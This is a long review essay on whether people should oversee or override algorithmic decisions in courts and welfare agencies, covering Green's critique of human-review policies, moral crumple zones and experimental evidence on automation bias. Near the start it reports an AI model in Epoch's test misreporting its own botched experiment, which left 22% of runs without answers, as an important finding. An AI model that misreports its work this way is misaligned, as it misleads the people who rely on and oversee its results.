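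The machine also has to be better at the goal that matters, not just at a proxy for it. Recent comparisons of people with general-purpose AI models show how much this can change the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train faults such as deception out of another model, and measured success on public benchmarks. The best AI methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But a clear score isn't always enough. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

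Results on ordinary office work are also mixed. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI graded models on its own tasks by the standards it applies to staff. The two leading models met 65% of those standards on average, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that needed judgment. One model ran an experiment with such a low limit on answer length that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. But Epoch dropped one charting task from the test because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and the group now partly automates that work.

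A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six newer models met the employee standard. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but Astra scored 17 points lower on the real tasks. None of these tasks resembles a bail hearing or a benefit claim, so a court or agency can't use the results to choose which decisions to automate. The results do suggest that it should test the software on the decision itself before removing the person.

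### When conditions change

An algorithm that once predicted more accurately than people may not keep that advantage. The British housing-benefit algorithm's positive predictive value halved within three years. In New York, a law that took effect in January 2020 let most people charged with nonviolent offences go free without bail. The defendants whom judges could still jail would then have been a very different mix from those in a model trained on arrests from before 2014.

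Grove and Meehl considered a similar worry about using a formula from one clinic in another. They replied that a formula with a 20% advantage could lose half of it and still be more accurate than the clinicians, and that clinicians also change as staff leave and others with different training replace them. They recommended that clinics keep a tally of the formula's correct and incorrect predictions, which a supervised clerk could do. This works well if every outcome eventually becomes known. In bail cases it works only for released defendants, so if a model wrongly rated a new group as dangerous, they could all be kept in jail and the mistake would never appear in the tally.

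### Accuracy and the right to decide

Even if the machine remains the better predictor, it doesn't follow that it should decide. It can estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court, but that estimate doesn't determine what likelihood is too high. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice of that threshold as a question of values. Defenders of the machine can agree, because a legislature could set the threshold and leave the software to apply it. People would then control the policy without being able to override individual results.

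A more basic objection is that the state shouldn't jail people based on predictions. Julia Dressel, who had earlier compared members of the public with COMPAS, told Yale Scientific that decisions before trial "shouldn't be based on someone's risk". She praised New York's 2020 reform, which the Center for Court Innovation expected to cut the number of pretrial detainees by 43%. That is about the same as the largest cut in Kleinberg's simulation, though the simulated cut came with no increase in crime. Dressel's objection applies to judges' predictions as much as to software's, so it supports releasing people whatever their risk rather than giving judges the final say.

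An agency could also respect an applicant's right to be heard by having an official hear them before the software decides, rather than afterwards. The official would correct the record and add what it left out, and the software would then combine the facts. Grove and Meehl similarly accepted that a formula could use a skilled clinician's ratings. This approach would preserve much of what officials learn from talking to applicants while limiting the harm from groundless overrides. It would still fail in a true broken-leg case, where the official learns something decisive that the software cannot use.

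## The case for overseeing the institution instead of the single decision

The two views so far concern who should decide a case once an agency has adopted the software. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that the earlier choice of whether to use the software at all matters more. He thinks that requiring a person to check each decision usually fails, and that it does harm by making poor systems look safe.

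### What the policies require

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Article 22 of the GDPR is the best known, and countries such as Kenya and South Africa have similar rules.

Another 14 stress that a person keeps discretion. Ten of these concern American tools that score criminal defendants or screen reports of child neglect. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, defended its child-welfare score by pointing out that supervisors have "full discretion" over which reports to investigate.

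The remaining seven ask for "meaningful" human input. None defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that the reviewer should be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. More recent American bills use much the same wording. According to the Social Science Research Council's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, some bar businesses from "solely relying" on AI, and others require a human to be the "final" decision-maker.

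### Why Green thinks reviewers fail

Green argues that restricting solely automated decisions changes little, because in courts and child welfare a person usually makes the final decision already. Elsewhere, an agency can get around the restriction by adding the kind of token reviewer Levitina describes. Some laws let people ask for human review after a decision, but people who have already been harmed must then know about the right and use it.

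Discretion helps only if people use it well, but Green cites a large body of research suggesting that they accept wrong outputs and reject right ones. For instance, London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

He doesn't expect "meaningful" human input to help much more. Reviewers in most high-stakes settings can already override the software. Explanations can mislead them, as in the antidepressant experiment, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Even when reviewers don't simply defer to the software, it may change how they decide. In experiments, people who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk relative to other considerations, without realising it.

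Bainbridge described part of the problem in 1983. Agencies adopt software because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, accepts all this and concludes that the software should decide. He argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and ignore advice when it would help most, so they should commit in advance to following the software. Green disagrees because he distrusts much of the software too. Many government algorithms have high error rates or leave out factors that should affect the decision.

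Green also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County that found staff were able to override many of the score's errors. That result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it is consistent with a weaker claim that agencies shouldn't assume they can.

### How a check can make a poor system look safe

Officials who worry that a tool is inaccurate may worry less once they promise that a person will review its output, even though the tool hasn't changed. Green thinks an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs many overrides.

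His main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about the COMPAS risk score. The state's supreme court let judges use the score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because a score that can't change any sentence can't improve sentencing, so there is no reason to use it. The court could reply that a score may change the outcome of a close case without being the only factor. But judges would then need a limit on how much weight to give the score, and a general appeal to discretion doesn't provide one.

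According to the public register of algorithms, the Dutch benefits tool Avola only supports caseworkers, who have the final say, but this safeguard might fail in practice. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which outdated personal data leads Avola to wrongly recommend a refusal. The caseworker believes that the tool simply implements the law, so they don't suspect the data and approve the refusal.

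*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares talk of a "human in the loop" with greenwashing. The phrase fits robotics, where sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine. A benefit decision has no such loop, so the phrase doesn't specify what the reviewer sees or when they can step in.

Green adds that even perfect reviewers would not solve the problem if the tool's purpose were unjust, because correcting its errors would make it harder to argue against using it. This argument will persuade only people who already object to the purpose. His evidence that human review protects bad software consists mostly of court opinions and statements by agencies and vendors. These show that people defend software by pointing to the reviewer, but not that agencies would otherwise have abandoned it.

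### Moral crumple zones

An agency's leaders choose the software, but when it fails, the person who approved the output is the easiest to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

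One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The Airbus's computers normally blocked dangerous moves by the pilots. When ice disabled the sensors that measure airspeed, control passed to the pilots without the usual protections. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. Lowering the nose would have fixed this. But the wings soon met the air at such a steep angle that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, which could make the correct move seem wrong.

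French investigators found several causes, including the frozen sensors, the system's feedback, and the crew's training and responses. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not on this plane. But American headlines focused on the pilots. Elish also points to two American rules. One makes the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft and directly responsible for it. The other counts an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When a handover goes wrong, these rules leave only the pilot to blame.

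The pilots did make a fatal error, and Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. Operators also don't always take the blame. After the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer, partly because investigators had spent months on the case before it became public.

Moral crumple zones weaken the argument that an accountable person will take more care. The threat of punishment can prevent only errors the person can avoid. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. Green reports that the same chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Such a match might still be useful as a lead, but only if detectives investigate it properly. The department's leaders chose to adopt a system that depended on detectives to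 catch its errors.

### Green's alternative

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable however accurate the software is, as he believes police facial recognition to be. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the software. Trust requires tests on the actual task, openness about the code and training data, and stricter standards when mistakes do more damage. His recommendations are roughly these:

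| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy software** | Software decides all or most of it | People decide, with software only if rigorous research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy software** | People decide, with software only if rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If the agency plans to combine people and software, it has to show that the combination works. Green suggests testing it in experiments with members of the public, then with the professionals who would use the tool, and monitoring it after adoption. The agency would have to assume that human review is ineffective until it had evidence otherwise. In 2022 he found no policy that required such tests before use.

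The public, or a body answerable to it, would then have to approve the agency's report. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments that want surveillance technology must already publish a report, discuss it at an open meeting and get the council's approval. For state and federal agencies, Green proposes a version of the process for making American regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how it has responded.

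Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check suggests what institutional oversight can achieve. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, Overheid.nl, the software used 15 pieces of data to pick out welfare applications to investigate further, and an employee checked the result. The city tested the tool for bias and promised to evaluate a pilot. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the city revised the model when tests revealed bias, but that some biases, including one against women, remained in the live pilot. The city then scrapped it. An employee looking at one application at a time could hardly have found that pattern. But the city had to run the tool on real applicants to find it, so a report written before adoption would not have been enough.

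### What the overseer is for

Legislators keep requiring human overseers despite these problems. The usual reasons are that overseers improve a system's performance, preserve human agency or give the public someone to hold responsible. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein argues that these reasons don't easily explain the requirements, because none of the benefits is easy to demonstrate. In his reading, studies consistently indicate that overseers don't improve performance or bring automation under human control, and that they end up with responsibility that isn't properly theirs.

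Goldenfein also criticises the research, arguing that experiments are highly stylised, that writing on human agency rarely discusses real systems, and that most authors treat oversight as a single thing. But if stylised experiments can't show that oversight works in a welfare office, they can't show that it fails there either.

He distinguishes three roles that the law gives overseers: final decision-maker, system operator and supply chain input. The Polish clerks seem to fit the first role, and the safety driver of a self-driving car the second. Each role creates a different relationship between the overseer and the organisation that controls the software. He argues that organisations use these roles to balance efficiency, legal compliance and liability. An agency might therefore keep a reviewer who catches few errors, because the reviewer is useful in other ways.

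In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) agrees that oversight is unreliable but is more hopeful about improving it. She argues that a reviewer's competence depends on relationships with colleagues, the software's developers and the people affected by the decisions, rather than being a fixed skill. A caseworker who sees a precise-looking score may stop asking colleagues for advice, which is one of the ways caseworkers learn to recognise a bad score. Users who work with developers can help repair data and monitor the model.

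If Banks is right, two agencies with identical software and rules could have very different oversight. Her essay doesn't test this theory. She cites a finding that leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did, but benefits scores don't involve that kind of flattery. An agency could test the theory by giving some randomly chosen teams time to discuss disputed scores and planting known errors to see which teams catch more. Managers control that time, so her theory keeps the case-level check but makes the institution responsible for it.

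### Objections

Reviewing a system as a whole does not help the person it wrongly refuses today. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that oversight of overall performance can handle large numbers of cases but detects harm to individuals late. If software wrongly refuses 20 people a week and the agency reviews it every six months, about 520 people could lose out before anyone notices. Software that is right 98% of the time may deserve approval, but it would still get 1,000 of 50,000 claims wrong.

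Green could answer that a reviewer who makes decisions worse doesn't help these people either. But an agency could have someone review only refusals, with power only to overturn them. That reviewer might waste public money, but couldn't take a benefit away from anyone the software had accepted.

Green's proposal also depends on agencies judging themselves honestly, because the agency that wants the software would choose the tests and write the report. Even an honest test can predict later performance poorly, as the pilot of Britain's housing-benefit algorithm did. Green intends public approval to be an independent check, but admits that getting the public properly involved remains an open challenge. Vendors may also hold the information that a proper review needs. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends that governments insist on audit rights in their contracts.

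Removing the case-level check could also remove the agency's main source of error reports. Suppose a fault affects 1 case in 2,000, and the agency handles 100,000 cases a year. An audit of 500 random cases has only about a 22% chance of including any of the 50 faulty ones. Now suppose caseworkers see every case and notice the fault 10% of the time. They would miss it in about 45 of the 50 affected cases. But if they notice independently, the chance that at least one of them spots it is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. So reviewers who fail to protect most of the people affected can still reveal a recurring fault, provided that they report it and someone investigates.

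### Evidence that would favour each side

The most direct test would be to randomly assign human checks to some of the decisions made by software that had passed an institutional review. If the checked decisions were no better than the unchecked ones, after weighting errors by the harm they do, the result would support Green's doubts about reviewers. If they were clearly better, institutional review alone would be inadequate for that kind of decision. The trial could also record whether a caseworker or an auditor first discovered each recurring fault.

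Testing Green's claim about false security requires a different experiment. Researchers could give councillors the same report on a flawed tool and tell half of them that a person will check every decision, without offering any evidence that the check works. If that half approved the tool more often, the promise of review would be causing the harm he describes. If approval rates were the same, his claim would look much weaker.

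Institutional review needs testing too. The evidence for it would be stronger if agencies often rejected or withdrew tools, as Amsterdam did, and if their reports before adoption predicted the error rates that independent auditors later found. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even with Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes emerging American state legislation that requires human review, impact assessments and agency oversight structures. These laws could provide some of this evidence, but if a state introduces all three requirements at once, researchers will struggle to tell which one reduced errors.

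## Do people catch the machine's mistakes? Evidence from experiments

All sides accept that people sometimes overrule a machine correctly, but they disagree about whether people can tell its wrong answers from its right ones well enough to correct more answers than they spoil. Experiments can measure this more cleanly than fieldwork because researchers can choose cases with known answers and compare people alone, the machine alone, and the two together.

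### The average of 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, so the results are mostly evidence about giving people the final say.

The experiments produced 370 comparisons on very different tasks. To put them on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

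People with a machine did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the machine (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In the example with a 10-point spread, the pair would beat people alone by 6.4 points and trail the better of the two by 2.3. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which the machine helps people, so the 0.64 may be too high, but they found no such signs for the −0.23.

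The result depended heavily on whether people or the machine performed better alone. When people did, the pair beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the machine did, the pair did worse than the machine (*g* = −0.54). Someone who chose at random between their own answer and the machine's would score halfway between the two, so the gains in the first case show that people can choose between the answers better than chance.

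The fake hotel reviews show how people can have some of this skill and still not have enough. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, ran that task and the bird task. In both, the pair beat people alone, but it beat the software only on birds. Suppose that people's errors and the software's errors were unrelated, and that the pair kept any answer both agreed on. We can then use the accuracy figures given earlier to estimate how well the pair handled the cases where only one of them was right:

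| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person is right | 15% of cases | 22% of cases |
| Only the software is right | 33% of cases | 14% of cases |
| Pair picks the right one of the two | 60% of the time | 86% of the time |
| Always following the stronger one would be right | 69% of the time | 61% of the time |

With the hotel reviews, people did better than chance at deciding whether to believe the software, but they would have done even better by always believing it. This skill can improve. Cabrera and colleagues found that describing how the software performed on particular kinds of cases helped people spot its failures and rely on it where it was more accurate.

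Results also varied by type of task. Pairs lost accuracy when choosing from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), which is what courts and benefit offices mostly do. They seemed to gain when creating content such as text or images (*g* = 0.19), though the gain was not clearly different from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues add that average accuracy can hide a benefit, as in the earlier example of missed bleeds.

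### Newer software

The systems in those experiments are now old, and few of them used generative AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update that covers only generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. The agents collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review.

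Again, people with AI beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most experimenters didn't test the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some of the agents' mistakes may remain. The outcomes also include speed and creative quality, which have little to do with catching errors.

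Better software may not solve the problem. In the 2024 review, a person and a machine together did worse than the machine alone on tasks where the machine outperformed the person, and there could be more such tasks as machines improve.

### Reviewers who change the wrong cases

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, studied what reviewers do wrong, which the averages don't show. Their 292 participants in Switzerland, mostly university students, each predicted how 20 American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. For each student, they saw a profile of nine facts, such as favourite subject and family background. Before each block of five profiles, participants chose whether to get predictions from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that both were equally accurate on average.

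For 108 participants, the prediction they received was final. The other 184 could change it as much as they liked. Everyone could earn a bonus for accuracy, but nobody learned the right answers during the experiment.

The freedom to make changes raised the share of choices in favour of the model from 66% to about 73%. It also slightly raised the average error of the final predictions, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. The reviewers changed 63% of the predictions, so they were not rubber-stamping, but they did not focus on the worst ones. They changed 60% of the worst quarter of predictions, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the others. Their changes to the worst predictions were also smaller, averaging 9.6 percentiles against 11.3 for the others.

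A likely reason is that the worst predictions looked plausible. If a student with an ordinary profile does brilliantly, a prediction of ordinary results is badly wrong but fits the profile. Participants had the same nine facts as the model, so they often had no evidence of the error. Accepting such a prediction therefore isn't automation bias. The experiment shows that letting people edit predictions can do harm when they have no extra information. It didn't test what a caseworker would do after interviewing the applicant.

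### Better than no advice, worse than the advice

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested how a risk score for criminal defendants affected the predictions of 554 people recruited online. Each participant read about 25 defendants whom courts had released before trial, and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be arrested again. A randomly chosen group also saw the score's estimate.

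The researchers rated each estimate by the formula

1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast earns 1, and a forecast of 50% always earns 0.75. They also counted false positives, treating an estimate of 50% as the threshold.

| | Average rating | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
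| People who saw the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The score made people more accurate, but they remained less accurate than the score itself. Later accounts sometimes report only one of these findings. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a review for the French data-protection authority, reports that people with the score made poorer decisions than the algorithm, but omits that they did better than people without the score.

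All the ratings are low. About 30% of the released defendants in the full data missed court or were arrested. If the 500 defendants in the experiment were typical, someone who answered "30%" every time would have received a rating of about 0.79, roughly the same as the people who saw the score. The score itself did only slightly better.

The more confident participants were, the worse they did, and their opinions of the score's accuracy had no clear relationship to how accurate it had been on their 25 cases. This suggests that reviewers can't be relied on to know when to trust their own judgment.

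The score also influenced participants differently depending on the defendant's race. When it was higher than people's unaided estimates, its influence was about 26% stronger if the defendant was black. Participants raised their estimate above the score for 30% of black defendants and 22% of white ones, partly because they reacted to details such as previous convictions, which the score had already taken into account. A court that tested only the software would miss this bias, because it arises when people use the score.

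### Why people accept wrong outputs

One cause of automation bias is that errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer suspects 80% of the software's errors and 10% of its correct answers. If the software gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong, the reviewer will suspect 240 cases, of which 160 are errors. If it gets only 20 wrong, the reviewer will suspect 114 cases, of which only 16 are errors. Overriding the software on suspicion alone would then do more harm than good, so a sensible reviewer would learn to ignore these suspicions and would let the 16 errors through.

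The reviewer could investigate all 114 cases, but that takes time, and reviewers usually have other work to do. Barot reports that people follow an algorithm's suggestions closely when they have very little time to decide. The Polish clerks were also short of time.

To investigate, a reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the software. A reviewer who sees only the score and the file it was based on can catch a misreading of the file, but not a false entry in it.

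It also matters whether people judge a case before they see the machine's assessment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Staff see its assessment, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. They never have to state a judgment of their own, so the assessment can anchor them, meaning that they adjust it too little. Staff agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Many of those agreements may concern prisoners it rated as low-risk, however, so we can't tell from these figures how often staff accept a mistaken high rating.

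People anchor on advice from other people as well as from machines. Barot describes an experiment in which doctors saw diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a person. The quality of the advice affected their diagnoses under both labels. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general effect of seeing advice before thinking the case through.

To measure the harm done by wrong advice, researchers need a group that judges the same cases without advice. Suppose people with wrong advice get 50% of those cases right, and people without advice get 70% right. The wrong advice then accounts for only 20 points of the 50% error rate, because people would have got 30% of the cases wrong anyway.

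### Why people reject right ones

Testing for algorithm aversion requires a different experiment, in which the machine is known to be more accurate than the alternative. In experiments from 2015 that Barot summarises, participants who watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to switch to human forecasts, even though the human errors were up to twice as large. Sele and Chugunova's participants, by contrast, knew the model was imperfect but never saw it fail, and they preferred it to an equally accurate person.

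One explanation is that people react more strongly to an error they see than to an average they read about. If so, the same office could show both automation bias and aversion. Staff might trust a new system too much until it makes an embarrassing mistake, and too little afterward.

### Feedback and learning

Participants in most of these experiments had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 review. The typical experiment had one session, about 30 cases and no practice, and participants never found out whether they had been right. Only 10 of the papers included groups that got feedback on outcomes.

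Pairs did somewhat better with feedback (*g* = 0.12) than without it (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger in experiments where the machine also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, pairs did clearly worse than the better of the person or machine alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, pairs seemed to do better than either the person or the machine alone (*g* = 0.3), but that estimate comes from only 24 comparisons and its interval includes zero.

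Berger and colleagues conclude that the literature underestimates what people and machines can do together. That may be right, but none of the experiments varied feedback at random, so those with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the always-right model persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong model 48%, so people had not learned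 to distrust the always-wrong model.

Participants' trust in the assistant started high and fell only when they saw evidence of errors. They may have had little else to judge it by, since the questions were deliberately difficult. In an earlier test, people choosing between two options got 47% right. The assistant was also instructed to mislead, which makes it different from a benefits score that is sometimes wrong. Still, the experiments support the idea that people need to see outcomes before they can judge an adviser.

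That is a problem for courts and welfare agencies, which may learn the right answer months later or never. Feedback on only a few memorable failures could also cause the kind of aversion found in 2015. Useful feedback would have to cover enough cases to show how often the machine is right and when it is wrong.

### Whether explanations help

An explanation could let a reviewer check the machine's reasoning, or it could just make the answer more convincing. The meta-analyses don't show which happens more often. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 review. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in future experiments, because the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways.

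In an experiment on used-car prices, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) found that explanations made the 240 participants more accurate, but not because participants caught more of the software's errors. The software was right 75% of the time, so accepting more of its advice would tend to raise their accuracy even if they couldn't tell good advice from bad. If the software had usually been wrong, the same explanations could have lowered their accuracy.

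The researchers also showed some participants two separate assessments by the software, one based on the car's photos and the other on its specifications. They chose cases where the software was equally accurate whether or not these assessments agreed. Participants followed the advice more often when they saw the assessments agree, as if this confirmed the advice, but seeing them disagree didn't change their decisions. A caseworker could make the same mistake with two scores from one system.

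Language models can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people answers to very hard maths and science problems, half of them wrong, and asked whether each was correct. Participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. The published accuracy figures imply these rates:

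| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Explanation supporting the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and supporting explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Arguments on both sides were the only format that clearly raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. But each group had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each, so the fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 53% to 47% represents about six answers and could easily be chance. The claim about traces also looks too strong, because traces raised acceptance of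 right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2.

Links to evidence might work better than arguments because readers can check the sources, though *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people do so while they work.

### Advice that people can question

The most encouraging recent result comes from a study of people's conversations with a language model. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with a model. Alone, they got 55.5% right. They improved by an estimated 24 percentage points with GPT-4o, which scored 71% by itself, and by 16 points with a small Llama model, which scored 39%. They also improved on questions that the model couldn't answer by itself, so they were not just copying its answers.

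Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw the AI's advice and an explanation but couldn't reply to it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people working alone. People with advice achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain they could have made by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

This suggests that being able to ask questions helps. But the two datasets used different tasks and different AI, so conversation may not explain the whole difference. Conversation can also make bad advice more convincing, as Jones and colleagues found when conversations with a language model persuaded people far more than a bare statement of its answer, including when the answer was wrong. People in Riedl and Weidmann's data were also solving problems with help, whereas a caseworker with a risk score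 usually has a finished recommendation and nobody to question.

### Online participants and trained officials

Many participants in these experiments were students or people doing short online tasks for a few dollars. A judge or caseworker has training, years of experience and a professional reputation to protect, and might catch errors that these participants would miss.

The 2024 review found no significant difference between types of participant, but the 2026 update found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people did. Results from crowdworkers may therefore understate how much advice helps professionals, though this doesn't show that professionals would outperform the machine.

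Expertise may also reduce trust without improving judgment. Barot reports that clinicians in the antidepressant experiment performed about the same with and without recommendations, and worse than the software alone either way. Those who knew more about such systems followed both right and wrong recommendations less often. Experts who reject good and bad advice alike will make fewer errors of automation bias but more of algorithm aversion.

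A stronger objection, cited by Berger and colleagues, is that some experiments don't give even an ideal decision-maker enough information to find the right answer. Sele and Chugunova's participants had no information that the model lacked, and Green and Chen's had only the defendant's race and gender in addition. Those who want an accountable person to decide say that officials' main advantage is access to information the model lacks, and these two experiments removed that advantage. The results are therefore evidence against asking officials to second-guess a score using the same file, but not against asking them to find out what the file is missing.

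## What happens when judges, caseworkers and managers can override

In several of the experiments, reviewers had no useful facts that the software lacked, but judges, caseworkers and managers often do. The dispute is whether they use those facts well enough for their overrides to improve decisions. Studies of real decisions can test this, but researchers can't tell from an override alone why someone made it. A judge who jails a defendant whom the software would release may know something alarming about that person, but may also just be stricter than the software's designers, or fear the blame if the defendant commits a crime.

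### Judges who go back to old habits

In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment a compulsory part of bail decisions. Megan Stevenson studied the effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, using data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people they released rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their previous habits.

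The default for defendants with low or moderate scores was release without money bail. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the release rate for these defendants would have risen from 63% to 100% if judges had always followed the tool. It actually rose to 67%. The median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time.

These figures show that the tool had little influence, but not whether the judges were wrong to resist it. Missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with releases, so some overrides may have prevented harm. But both tend to rise when more people are released, whoever chooses them. To find out who chooses better, we would have to compare the judges' choices with the tool's at the same number of releases. A comparison of Kentucky before and after the law can't do that, and it may also reflect other changes around the same time.

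### Overrides with a different goal

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies and sex offences, but judges still decided the sentences. For nonviolent offenders, a low score led to a recommendation to keep the person out of jail or prison.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared nonviolent offenders with scores just above or below the cutoff. The two groups were nearly alike except for the tool's recommendation, which therefore probably caused any difference in their sentences. Those on the low-risk side were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The tool had some influence on sentencing, although judges followed fewer than half of its recommendations to keep someone out of custody.

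The researchers then compared offenders who were eligible for a score with those who weren't, before and after the tool arrived. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders didn't change, which suggests that judges had moved prison time from people with low scores to people with high ones. If the scores had helped judges recognise risk, reoffending should have fallen, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did. They also checked whether prison had cancelled out a benefit by making high-risk people more likely to reoffend, but found that prison reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

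Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. After the tool was introduced, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges always followed the tool, the increase was 15 points.

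A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high risk score may agree that the defendant is likely to reoffend, so this override shouldn't be counted as a failed prediction. Stevenson and Doleac think earlier research may therefore have exaggerated how badly judges predict. That includes research on bail, where the law is supposed to exclude reasons for leniency that are unrelated to risk.

Whether Virginia's overrides made sentencing better depends partly on how we weigh less imprisonment against more reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a later simulation in which judges followed every recommendation to keep someone out of custody. Sentences became shorter and fewer people went to prison, but reoffending rose slightly. These results rest on the assumption that prisoners, if released, would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, which would be wrong if judges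 had good reasons for imprisoning them.

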